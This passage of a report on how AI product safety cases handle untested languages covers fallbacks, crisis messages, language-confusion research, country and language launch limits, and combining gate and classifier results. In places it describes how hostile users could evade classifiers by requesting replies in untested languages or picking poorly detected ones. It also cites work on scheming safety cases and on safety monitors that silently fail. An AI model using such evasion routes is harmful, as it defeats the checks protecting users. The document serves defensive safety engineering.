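OpenAI reaches a similar result through the general rules in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. When instructions conflict, the one with higher authority prevails, and a developer's instruction outranks a user's. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and look for the intention behind an ambiguous one. A developer's clear instruction to reply in English would therefore override a user's preference for French, while a vague one would leave the model to guess what the developer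 wanted.

Even a clear instruction about which language to reply in controls only the language of the reply. The model still processes a Tagalog message and acts on it, and an English answer to a harmful Tagalog request can be just as dangerous as one in Tagalog. OpenAI treats disallowed content the same in every language, so its rule also applies in languages where nobody has tested whether the model follows it.

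### A rule for choosing

A fallback can do harm in two ways: the customer may get a wrong response or may get no useful response in time. Let *p* be the chance that a response is wrong, *W* the lasting harm if it is, and *D* the lasting harm from delay. "Lasting" means whatever remains after the company has done its best to put things right, so a mistake that is easy to reverse counts for little. Responding is better than declining when:

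p × W < D

In a tested language, the tests put an upper bound on *p*. In Tagalog, the company has no bound, so a cautious safety case should set *p* to 1 and let the system respond only if *W* is smaller than *D*. The company can still make *W* tiny for many questions by restricting the response. For example, a wrong delivery date in a prewritten sentence is easy to correct. Free text in Tagalog could contain anything, so its *W* is always large.

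If both harms are large, the company needs a response that reduces *D* without risking *W*, which usually means checked wording and a person:

| | Delay does little lasting harm | Delay could do serious or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrong response is easy to put right** | Send a looked-up answer in fixed wording, with a warning (a question about a delivery date) | Do the same and alert a person (a late parcel of medicine) |
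| **A wrong response could do serious or lasting harm** | Decline, or ask the customer to switch (a request to redirect a parcel) | Send checked safety information at once and pass the conversation to a person (a message about suicide) |

The system should treat a request for help with a crime like a request to redirect a parcel, since refusing it does no harm. Hostile customers may claim an emergency to get different treatment, so an urgent message must never unlock extra tools or free text.

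The company has to judge how serious a message is in a language it can't reliably read. It can use translation to flag messages for more cautious treatment, but it will miss some serious ones. Its default reply therefore has to be acceptable as an answer to the most serious message it might receive.

### A message about suicide in Tagalog

Suppose a customer writes in Tagalog that a parcel hasn't come, that nothing ever works out, and that everyone would be better off without them. The gate correctly identifies Tagalog and replies in English that it can't respond. The system has followed its scope statement, but a customer who expressed a wish to die has received a refusal, possibly one they can't read.

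Both developers' rules call for more. Anthropic wants Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. OpenAI asks for a supportive reply that points to people who can help, even if the user only hints at suicide. But neither rule can take effect if the gate stops the message before it reaches the model. SafeShield has the same weakness because it can give the model special instructions for a request that suggests self-harm only after admitting the request. If the company added a language gate to the admission step, a Tagalog speaker's request would be blocked before the model received those instructions.

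The crisis check therefore has to come before the language gate. The company could run it on both the original message and an English translation. A warning from either would immediately send the customer a fixed message in Tagalog and English, written by people with crisis training and checked by Tagalog speakers. The message would explain that the assistant is automated, urge the customer to get help now, and give a number to call. The number has to match the customer's country, not their language, because a helpline in Manila is of little use to someone in London. The system would also alert a trained employee and keep the chat open.

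This check will miss some messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity. Translation causes more misses, especially of hints and idioms. The company can reduce the harm by including a line about urgent help in every out-of-scope reply. A customer with a late parcel will sometimes see a helpline number, but this inconvenience is minor enough to justify a very sensitive threshold.

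There is also a case for letting the model answer freely in Tagalog. A capable model might write something kinder and more relevant than any fixed text, and some people will talk to a chatbot but won't call a number. A company that runs a general or companionship app should consider this seriously, because its users are more likely to bring up suicide. It should first test the model's Tagalog replies in such conversations, since a harmful reply can't be taken back. For the parcel company, fixed wording and a person are the better choice.

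Either kind of company can add crisis messages in a language to its scope before any other use of that language. For example, Tagalog speakers could write 300 crisis messages, some direct and some that only hint at a crisis, and the company could measure how many the system responds to correctly. It could then claim that the system recognises and responds to crisis messages in Tagalog, while keeping all other uses of the language out of scope.

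## What if the model answers in a language nobody requested?

Gates and fallbacks act on what the customer sends. Even if the parcel company's gate is right about every message, the assistant can still reply in a language the company never tested. A customer might write, "Where is my parcel? Reply in Tagalog." The gate passes the message because it is in English, and the assistant replies in an excluded language. Models also sometimes answer in the wrong language or switch partway through without being asked, an error called language confusion.

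### Whole responses, lines and words

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this problem "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* and built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure it. The wrong language may appear throughout a response, in some of its lines, or only in a stray word. The benchmark has 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of the prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same one. In the other 4,500, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in another language.

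The two main scores are:

line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the right language / all responses

word-level pass rate = responses with no wrong line or word / responses with no wrong line

Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies contain a line in the wrong language, and 24 of the other 960 contain a stray word from another language. The pass rates are 96% for lines and 97.5% for words. Multiplying them gives the share of replies with no detected error, 93.6%.

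The word-level check is narrow. In languages such as Hindi and Arabic, it looks for English dictionary words, and in languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts. It would miss a Tagalog word in an English reply. The benchmark also stops each reply at 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and tests only one turn of conversation.

When users wrote in the same language they expected the answer in, Llama 3 70B had a line-level pass rate of 46.0%, and its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99.0%. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on these prompts and 92.4% when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language.

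### Rates in newer models

Stray characters are now rare in the best models. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models on translating English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. It used only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters. Latin letters appeared in 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's translations, 0.50% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57%, 0.04% and none, respectively. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did worse, with Latin letters in 5.07% of its translations and Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27%.

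Models answer in the wrong language far more often when a prompt mixes languages. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) wrote English questions containing a few Korean nouns, and native speakers confirmed they would expect an English answer. GPT-5.1 answered in English only 24.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 21.7%. With Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 8.8%. Results also worsened with Indonesian, which shares the Latin alphabet with English, so different scripts are not the whole cause. The parcel company's gate would probably pass an English message that quotes a Tagalog product name, and the assistant might then answer in Tagalog.

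Text that the customer did not write can have the same effect. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put one irrelevant Hindi sentence, which included an instruction to ignore it, before each of 500 English trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B used Devanagari in 58.2% of its answers, while four other models did so in at most 1.2%. Three of those four instead answered "I don't know" much more often. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may be out of date, but the test resembles the company's assistant reading a delivery note in another language.

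### Why choosing the likeliest word is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible token a probability, and the software usually draws at random from the most probable few. Marchisio and colleagues use "confusion point" for the position where a wrong-language token first appears. They found nine such points in 15 Chinese replies from Cohere's Command R. The software was choosing among an average of 3.56 tokens at those points and 1.61 elsewhere, so the model tended to switch languages where several continuations were plausible. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, lowered the word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%.

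Always taking the most probable token helped only slightly in the translation test, reducing the share of responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%. This method prevents an error when a right-language token is the most probable. But when Zhang and colleagues examined confusion points in Qwen3-8B, they found that the wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time. In those cases, taking the top token guarantees an error that a random draw would sometimes avoid.

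A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so software can usually remove tokens in the wrong language and still have a good one to choose. Suppose that at some point in a Hindi reply, a Chinese token has a probability of 45% and two Hindi tokens have 35% and 20%. Masking the Chinese token sets its probability to zero and raises the Hindi tokens to about 64% and 36%.

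Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to do this. Despite the name Language Confusion Gate, it filters the model's output and does not check inputs. At each step it reads the model's internal state and predicts which of four families the next token may belong to: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or everything else. The researchers trained it on the model's own predictions after correcting for a bias in how the model scores tokens:

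score = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos(h, e)

Here *h* is the internal state and *e* is the token's vector. Tokens from languages with plenty of training text tend to have longer vectors, so they can score highly even when their direction matches *h* less closely. Dividing by ‖e‖ removes that advantage. The researchers note that vector length cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages have long vectors.

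The filter's four script families are too broad for the parcel company. English, Swahili and Tagalog all belong to the Latin family, so the filter cannot stop an English reply from switching to Tagalog. It also never masks the "everything else" family, which includes Devanagari. It would mainly help keep Chinese or unwanted English out of Hindi replies.

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) adds a fixed amount to the score of every token in the wanted script, which leaves the relative probabilities of those tokens unchanged. Given only an explicit instruction to write in Korean, Llama 3 8B wrote 27.3% of its summaries in the wrong language. Boosting reduced this to 10.4%. The method works less well for languages that share the Latin alphabet.

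### Changing the model itself

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B by estimating, at each layer, which token the model would produce next. English tokens dominated the middle layers whatever the prompt's language. Tokens in the user's language overtook them in the last few layers when the reply was correct, but not when it was confused.

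One token can determine much of what follows. When Nie and colleagues replaced the token at the confusion point with the one that a multilingual version of the model would have produced, the line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. They then compared the two versions to find 100 neurons that contributed to confusion and set their activity to zero. They describe the result as comparable to multilingual training for most languages, but the edited model wrote 77.8% of lines in the right language, and only 40.3% in Korean, while the multilingual version averaged 98.0%.

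Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, adjust the model's internal state at every layer. They ran translations of the same sentences through the model and averaged its internal states for each language. Subtracting the average across all languages removed what the sentences had in common and left a vector for each language. While the model writes, the software adds the vector for the wanted language and, if the prompt is in another language, subtracts that language's vector:

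new state = *h* + α (r_target − r_source) / ‖r_target − r_source‖

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment.

Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, retrain the model only at confusion points. Their method lowers the probability of wrong-language tokens there and tries to preserve the balance among the others. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on whole responses. The studies used different tests, so the rows below show each remedy's own before-and-after results and do not rank the methods:

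| Remedy | Language result | Task result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by family, Qwen3-8B | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters: 4.5% to 0.1% | Translation score (BLEU): 12.1, unchanged |
| Switching off 100 neurons, Llama 3 8B | Lines in the right language: 35.7% to 77.8% | Language-inference test: 46.4 to 44.9 |
| ReCoVeR, Llama 3.1 8B, reply language differs from prompt | Lines in the right language: 33.1% to 93.7% | Correct answers in the right language: 16.6% to 25.4% |
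| Ordinary fine-tuning, four models | Clean responses: 96.7% to 99.1% | Mean accuracy: 58.4% to 50.7% |
| TLPO, four models | Clean responses: 96.7% to 99.2% | Mean accuracy: 58.4% to 58.1% |

ReCoVeR raised the share of lines in Swahili from 38.6% to 72.4%, but correct Swahili answers fell from 22.2% to 13.1%, a drop that is not visible in its average. With a trained adjustment, correct Swahili answers rose to 25.8% instead. When users wrote and expected answers in the same language, the basic version did not improve how often the model used that language, and it lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. An earlier steering method lowered accuracy to 52.8%.

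These experiments measured knowledge, translation and reasoning, not refusals of harmful requests. Choo and colleagues warn that correcting the language does not make the content safe, and that toxic patterns may persist or grow stronger in the target language. The parcel company would therefore have to repeat its safety tests after applying any of these remedies. If it uses the model through an API, it probably can't apply most of them and has to rely on instructions, the temperature setting and checks on the reply.

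### When another language belongs in the reply

A Hindi reply can correctly contain a tracking code, a street name or "iPhone". In tests by Choo and colleagues, 96.7% of the original models' responses passed when English words were allowed, and 63.3% passed when any English word counted as an error. A claim that "97% of replies are in the right language" therefore needs a rule for which words count as errors. When they trained models under the strict rule to suppress all English, every method they tried reduced accuracy.

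Filters can remove legitimate words too. Zhang and colleagues collected translations containing English that human judges considered natural, and their filter would have allowed 86.7% of those English tokens and blocked the rest. The company should write down its exceptions, such as names, addresses, codes and short quotations from the customer's message, and include them in its tests.

Bilingual users usually don't say which language they want a reply in. Oh and colleagues examined 335 real Korean–English conversations and found that users specified a reply language in only 45. People generally expected an answer in the language that supplied their sentence's grammar. When they gave an instruction in one language about a text in another, they expected summaries in the instruction's language but revisions in the text's language.

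The parcel company's scope statement calls for English replies to all mixed messages. This rule is easy to test, but a customer who writes a Swahili sentence containing "tracking number" would probably prefer a reply in Swahili. Since the company has declared both languages, it could change the rule without leaving its scope, provided it tested the new replies.

The company should not expect the model to apply such a rule reliably. When Oh and colleagues put the grammar rule in the system prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate rose from 21.7% to 96.5%, but GPT-5.1 reached only 41.5% and Qwen 2.5 fell from 75.2% to 26.0%. All the models were nearly perfect when the prompt named the language. The company's software could therefore choose the language and add "Reply in Swahili" to each request. The language identifier's mistakes would then affect replies as well as which requests are accepted, so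 the company would have to test the two steps together.

### What can go wrong in a product

A correct answer can be useless to someone who can't read the language it is written in. In the trivia test, Llama-3.1-8B switched script on 148 questions it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence. Marwah and colleagues found that 120 of the switched answers were still correct but written in Devanagari. If the assistant tells an English-speaking customer in Hindi not to open a parcel with a leaking battery, the company's records may show a warning that the customer couldn't understand. Fixed wording, like that of the crisis messages, would avoid this for the most important warnings.

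If a reply switches to a language in which the company has not tested its safety classifier, the company cannot claim any protection from that classifier. A hostile customer can cause this by asking in English for a Tagalog answer. The company should block replies in undeclared languages even when the customer requested them, and tell the customer which languages are available.

A tool call or document in the wrong language may reach its recipient before anyone notices. If the assistant writes a courier's delivery instructions in Hindi for a driver in Manchester, the driver may leave the parcel in the wrong place. If it enters a translated word where the refund software expects "damaged", the software may reject the claim. The benchmark excludes prompts that require code or data formats, so its pass rates don't measure how often such errors occur. The company can limit many fields to a fixed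 list of values and check the language of any free text before sending it.

Wrong-language replies also complicate safety tests. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) points out that a model that fails to answer in the intended language leaves no valid output in that language to evaluate. If the assistant uses English to refuse 50 of 300 harmful requests written in Hindi, those refusals may be safe, but they don't show what it would write in Hindi. The company should report them separately, as it does confused answers.

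### Measuring the output side

Confusion and scope are different things to measure. A Tagalog reply that the customer requested is not confusion, but it is outside the scope. A Swahili reply to a Hindi speaker is confusion, even though the company has declared both languages. An output-side claim should therefore state:

- which reply language the company expects for each declared input language and mixture, and which exceptions it allows;
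- how many replies are in the wrong language as a whole, contain a wrong line or contain a wrong word, with an upper bound for each rate;
- how many replies are in an undeclared language, including when testers ask for one;
- separate results for refusals, warnings, tool calls and documents;
- the system prompt, temperature, reply length and number of turns in the tests, and whether the prompts included notes in other languages.

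For Swahili, the entry might read: "The assistant answers Swahili messages in Swahili. In 600 test conversations, two contained a line in another language, which gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the rate. Names, addresses, codes and quotations are exempt. The assistant declines requests to reply in undeclared languages."

The company can also check each reply before sending it. This is easier than checking the customer's message, because the company already knows which language to expect and the assistant's text is usually longer and better spelt. Mistakes also do less harm. Suppose 0.5% of a million daily replies are in the wrong language, and the check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 14,450 replies a day, including 9,950 that were in the right language. The company can generate all the flagged replies again with the language named in the prompt, so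 most customers would notice only a short delay. If the second attempt also fails, the software can send a fixed message. About 500 wrong-language replies a day would still get through. The check must run before any text appears on the customer's screen, so the company can't display each word as the model writes it.

The check has to continue after launch because the fault may not be in the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a server misconfiguration in August 2025 that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Earlier tests of the model could not have revealed the fault, so the company should track the rate of wrong-language replies every day and investigate any sudden rise.

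## Do launches limited by country or language enforce a safety scope?

Technology companies often launch products only in certain countries or only on devices set to certain languages. These limits apply to people or devices, whereas a declared scope applies to messages, and people in any one country write in many languages. The parcel company could therefore still receive messages in other languages if it tried to avoid some of the work of checking every message and reply by opening its assistant only to customers in Britain, or only on phones set to English.

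### What each control restricts

| Control | What it keeps out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account country | Accounts registered in unlisted countries | Every language that account holders use; accounts registered with a false or old address |
| Network address | Connections that appear to come from unlisted places | Every language people use in the listed places; anyone who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) there |
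| App store region | Downloads from other countries' stores | Use through a website or another app; copies that people installed before moving |
| Device language | Devices set to an unlisted language | Whatever the user types, says, pastes or photographs |
| Interface language | Menus and buttons in unlisted languages | The language of the conversation itself |
| Licence terms | Uses of a model that the licence forbids | Anything a company does in breach of the licence; uses the licence doesn't mention |

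The first three controls are geographical, and none of them restricts which language a customer writes in. If the parcel company opened the assistant only to Kenyan accounts because it had tested Swahili, a customer in Nairobi could still write in Kikuyu or Luo. The same limit would shut out a Swahili speaker with a British account, even though their messages are within the declared scope.

Users can change some of these settings themselves. In 2024, before Apple offered its AI features on iPhones in the European Union, MacRumors published a workaround in which users set the phone's region to the United States and its language to US English, then joined the waiting list. In *iPadOS 27 beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user in Canada reported that the waiting-list option appeared after they changed their region to the United States. This is one person's experience with test software,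 but it shows that changing region can take little effort.

Interface language settings restrict use even less. Meta says the mobile app for Horizon, its virtual-reality platform, follows the phone's language. If Meta doesn't support that language, the app uses a supported local one or English. On a phone set to Hindi in Britain, the app would therefore show its menus in English but otherwise work as usual.

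### Launches by language

Google launched its chatbot Bard in English in March 2023, according to Google's *Meet Bard in Arabic* (2023). The Star's *Google launches ChatGPT rival Bard in EU, Brazil* (2023) reports that on 13 July Google expanded Bard from three languages (English, Japanese and Korean) to more than 40 and opened it in the EU and Brazil.

The Star linked the European delay to the EU's plans to regulate AI, while Neowin's *Google Bard is now available in the EU and Brazil* attributed it to privacy information that Google had not yet provided. In a statement quoted by Neowin, Google mentioned talks with experts, policymakers and privacy regulators and promised to use its AI Principles to guide further expansion. The statement does not make adding a language conditional on a test in that language.

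At 300 prompts per language, the parcel company would need at least 11,100 prompts to add 37 languages at once. Google may have run tests on that scale or larger, but we can't tell from the number of supported languages whether it did, or whether Bard declined messages in other languages or tried to answer them.

Apple's current support page requires users of its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, to set their device and Siri, its assistant, to the same supported language. heise online's *Apple Intelligence* reported that Apple planned to begin with US English in October 2024, and 9to5Mac counted 16 languages by the release of iOS 26.1. The list for iOS 27 is unchanged: English, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish, Turkish, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean, and simplified and traditional Chinese. Apple gives no reason for this selection.

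Some Apple Intelligence features don't work in all 16 languages. Suggestions in Mail are only in English, and the Vision Pro headset supports nine languages. Siri AI, the new version of Siri announced in June 2026, was English-only at first, according to MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that support for French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish was due in October. A safety case that cited "the languages of Apple Intelligence" would therefore be wrong about several features.

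As a language gate, the device setting blocks some uses in supported languages and lets through some input in unsupported ones. Someone whose phone is set to Hindi can't use Apple Intelligence even to summarise an English email. Cult of Mac explains to readers who want Siri AI that they can switch the phone to English and keep a keyboard in another language, so someone who does this can still type in Hindi. Whether Siri AI then answers in Hindi depends on the model and any checks around it. The setting may restrict speech more than typing if it also fixes the language that the speech recogniser expects.

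### Launches by country

A country limit doesn't necessarily limit language, as Apple's rules for mainland China show. Apple Intelligence doesn't work on supported devices bought there. On devices bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the user is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there. A visitor to Shanghai with an American phone and an American account can therefore still use it, even in Chinese, because it supports both written forms of the language. Apple says it withholds new features in China because of regulatory requirements.

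In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple announced that it would withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union but offer it there on Macs and the Vision Pro. The limit therefore depends on the device and does not restrict language.

Apple's stated reason is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on competition in large digital platforms. Apple says regulators interpret the law as requiring it to give rival assistants extensive access to users' devices without essential protections. It proposed launching Siri AI while introducing a safer route for rivals over 18 months, and says the European Commission refused. This reason is partly legal and partly about privacy and security, but the security risk Apple describes comes from what other assistants could do with their access, not from how Siri AI behaves in an untested language.

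Meta's Muse is an agent that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for its user. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. It reached Canada ten days later, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026). The United Kingdom followed in November and the EU on 7 December, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026). *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) lists no supported languages and gives no reason for starting in the United States.

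Meta had been more specific about Meta AI, its earlier chatbot. In October 2024, it named some of the countries it was adding, including the United Kingdom and Brazil, and listed the languages, with Tagalog first and Arabic, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese to follow (Meta, 2024). A reviewer could have asked Meta for its Tagalog test results on the day it added the language, whereas a reviewer of Muse would first have to find out which languages Meta means to support.

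A country limit is especially poor at restricting the languages an agent handles, because the agent reads web pages and emails that its user did not write. Meta's EU announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), begins with examples such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps. An American could have made the same request in September, and Muse would probably have had to read French websites to carry it out.

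Meta says a separate agent has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and that Muse checks with the user before sending an email or buying something. Meta presents these safety measures as part of the product and doesn't use them to explain the order in which it launched Muse in different countries. Vegvari reports that Meta informed the European Commission before the EU launch, but that doesn't show that European law caused the delay.

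Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+ combines a country limit with a language limit. Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* include a device set to a supported language and a personal account set to a supported location. Amazon (2026) gives these starting dates for countries outside the United States:

| Country | Start of Early Access |
|---|---|
| Canada | 20 November 2025 |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 |
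| Italy | 15 April 2026 |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 |
| France | 26 May 2026 |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 |
| India | 16 September 2026 |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 |

During Early Access, customers either wait for an invitation or buy a new eligible device, which limits the number of users and may also help sales. Amazon explains its local versions in terms of quality and doesn't give safety as its reason for launching country by country. It says its engineers and linguists worked with local teams on accents, manners and culture. Better quality may also make the product safer. For example, the Japanese word "daijōbu" can mean "yes, please" or "no, thank you", and an assistant that misunderstood it could place an order the customer had declined.

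In Canada, customers can set a device to both English and French, and Amazon says Alexa+ replies in whichever language they use. A Tagalog speaker in Toronto with a suitable account and device setting also meets both requirements, whatever language they speak to the device. It is not clear from the requirements alone whether Alexa+ would decline, misunderstand or answer a request in Tagalog.

Reviewers should not infer a safety motive from any of these launches. Apple has not said that it tested Siri AI's refusals only in English, or that tests in French went well. A reviewer who read the first claim into "English only" would then see the addition of French as proof of the second.

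### A licence limit on territory and modality

Meta's Llama licences restrict use by territory and modality together. In *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta explains that its policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 do not grant companies and individuals based in the EU rights to the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. A company whose principal place of business is outside the EU may use these models, even with developers in its EU office, and may sell the resulting product in the EU, where people may use it.

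If the parcel company is based in Manchester, it can therefore build an assistant on a multimodal Llama model and let customers in Hamburg send it photographs of their parcels. A competitor based in Hamburg can't build the same assistant for the same customers. The restriction limits who may develop the product but not which images reach the model, so those images can still contain German or Turkish writing.

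Meta explains the rule without giving a reason for it, so the restriction is not evidence that the models are unsafe with images from Europe or safe elsewhere. A licence has no technical effect on a model that someone has already downloaded, so the licensor has to discover a breach and act on it.

### Why a leaky limit can still help

A limited launch can greatly reduce the number of untested conversations. Suppose the parcel company would receive 5 million messages a day from a worldwide launch, 10% of them outside the declared scope, and 1 million a day from a launch only in Britain, 2% of them outside the scope. Launching only in Britain would cut out-of-scope messages from 500,000 a day to 20,000, a reduction of 96%. If the company also has a gate that catches 90% of them, 2,000 a day would get through instead of 50,000.

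These numbers are a good reason to start small, even if the limit is imperfect. A small launch also gives the company real customer messages for its tests sooner than waiting for a perfect limit would, and lets it fix faults before the assistant reaches more people.

The country limit stops none of the 20,000 out-of-scope messages from Britain. It also excludes about 3.5 million in-scope messages a day from other countries, or 78% of the in-scope messages a worldwide launch would bring. The limit is effective at reducing exposure but does a poor job of separating tested languages from untested ones.

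How much it helps to have fewer out-of-scope conversations depends on the harm. Wrong delivery advice mainly affects the customer who receives it, so cutting these conversations by 96% will cut this harm by about 96% if the failure rate stays the same. But one person who obtains instructions for a serious crime can pass them on, and that person may already have a British account or be able to get one.

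A launch in a single country can also be large. Amazon reports that Japanese customers asked Alexa more than 410 million questions in a year. If an assistant answered that many questions and gave a dangerous answer to one in 100,000, it would give about 4,100 dangerous answers.

### When a limited launch counts as enforcement

A launch limit counts as enforcement in a safety case only if it matches the scope the company tested. A country limit can match some entries in that scope, such as Kenyan Swahili, British accents or a crisis helpline number checked for one country, and so help keep the product close to the tests. But users in Britain can still write or speak in Polish, so the company also needs a gate that examines each message.

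The company also has to measure how much out-of-scope use gets past the limit. People who speak the relevant languages could read a random sample of 3,000 messages from admitted accounts, taken before the gate acts. If 60 are outside the scope, the observed rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 2.5%. Testers should separately try to gain access by changing the region setting, using a VPN and switching keyboards.

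Before expanding, the company needs evidence about the messages it will receive afterward. A month with few incidents in Britain is weak evidence about safety in Tagalog. If one British message in 1,000 is in Tagalog, the sample of 3,000 will contain about three. The company could find more by searching its traffic for Tagalog, but people who write it in Britain may write differently from customers in Manila.

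Companies often announce launch dates well in advance. Amazon plans to bring Alexa+ to more than ten further countries in 2027. An announced date is compatible with a safety case if the company would postpone the launch when a test fails. The ten days between Muse's American and Canadian launches left little time for new French tests, but Meta could have run them before September. A reviewer cannot tell from the launch dates alone whether Meta waited for evidence, and would need the dates and results of those tests.

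The parcel company could add this entry to its scope statement: "The assistant is open to accounts registered in the United Kingdom. This restriction reduces exposure, but we rely only on the gate to exclude untested languages. We will open the assistant in Kenya only after the Swahili and English–Swahili tests on messages from Kenyan customers meet the claim's limit, and after we have tested the gate on Kikuyu and Luo."

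## How do the parts combine into one argument, and when must it be revised?

The parcel company has separate test results for its assistant, gate, classifier, fallbacks and replies. The board needs a single claim to decide whether to launch, so the company has to show how the results support that claim and keep it accurate as the product and its customers change.

### The assembled argument

Suppose the company now declares English, Swahili and Hindi in Devanagari, in typed messages and in photographs. It starts with the top claim, because vague wording does the most damage there. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They found that the argument did not define severe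 harm or quantify the remaining risk, and they could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails.

The company's argument, with invented figures, might read:

| Part | Claim or condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant gives a harmful answer to at most 100 of every million messages in each channel, resists determined users for at least 20 hours, and does no serious harm when it declines a message | All the claims below |
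| Context | Release 4.0 with its system prompt, gate and classifier; British accounts; the three languages; typed text and photographs. A "harmful answer" gives usable help with one of the eight kinds of harm tested | Version records and the scope statement |
| Typed messages in scope | The classifier misses at most 5% of harmful requests, and the assistant complies with at most 5% of those | Prompts in each language, plus the assistant's answers to every request the classifier missed |
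| Photographs in scope | Text extraction and the classifier together miss at most 14.5% of harmful requests, and the assistant complies with at most 5% of those | Photographs with writing in each script, sent through the whole chain |
| Gate | It passes at least 97% of in-scope messages and stops at least 90% of the others | Customers' messages that speakers have labelled, with separate results for each language |
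| Fallback | Customers whose messages the gate stops can understand the reply, and people in crisis get help | Speakers' checks of the wording, crisis-message tests and staffing records |
| Outputs | At most 1% of replies contain an undeclared language | Test conversations, including requests for other languages |
| Determined users | Skilled testers need at least 20 hours to find a method that works repeatedly | Timed attempts by people who speak declared and undeclared languages |
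| Upkeep | The company notices when a claim stops being true and acts within a week | Monitoring records and rehearsals |

The claims fit together because they cover every message, which is either in scope and admitted, out of scope and admitted by mistake, or stopped. The classifier and the assistant's own refusals protect against harmful messages in scope. The gate is the main protection against harmful messages out of scope, and the fallback determines what happens to users whose messages the gate stops.

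The company also has to test the connections between these parts. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 cases in 11 software projects where a safety check kept running but its evidence did not reach the point where it was needed. In one version of NeMo Guardrails, a detector correctly flagged some text, but the software never passed the result to the step that blocks output. Testing only the detector's accuracy would have missed this fault. In other cases, a check that read text messages could overlook images. Liao chose cases that were easy to reproduce, so the count doesn't measure how common such faults are.

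In Liao's test for them, an engineer puts a known marker only in the channel under test, then confirms that the check detects it and that the system acts on it. The parcel company could photograph a card with a marker phrase on it and confirm that the assistant never answers the phrase.

### How many harmful messages get through?

In the earlier gate example, a million typed messages a day became 950,600 admitted in-scope messages and 2,000 out-of-scope messages that slipped through. Suppose 1% of each group is harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of harmful messages in scope and 40% of those outside it. The number that get past the classifier each day is:

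- in scope: 950,600 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 475;
- outside the scope: 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 8.

Out-of-scope messages make up less than 2% of this total, but an out-of-scope message that the gate admits is eight times as likely as an in-scope one to be harmful and missed by the classifier. To reduce the total, the company should start with the classifier, because halving its in-scope miss rate would stop about 238 more harmful messages a day, while a perfect gate would stop eight.

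Out-of-scope messages matter more once the assistant's own refusals are counted. If the assistant complied with 2.5% of the 475 in-scope messages, the limit in the company's earlier scope statement, it would give about 12 harmful answers. The company has no refusal tests outside the scope, so it should assume that the assistant answers all eight out-of-scope messages. Those eight would then account for about 40% of the harmful answers.

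### When harmful users choose their language

These figures assume that harmful users write in the same languages as everyone else, but they can choose whichever language works best.

A harmful in-scope message has a 97% chance of passing the gate and a 5% chance of passing the classifier, so its chance of passing both is 4.85%. For an average out-of-scope message, the chance is 10% × 40%, or 4%. A hostile user therefore gains nothing by switching to an average excluded language. Switching helps only if the gate misses the chosen language more than about 12% of the time, since 12% × 40% is roughly 4.85%. A few languages can easily have miss rates above 12% even when the average is 10%.

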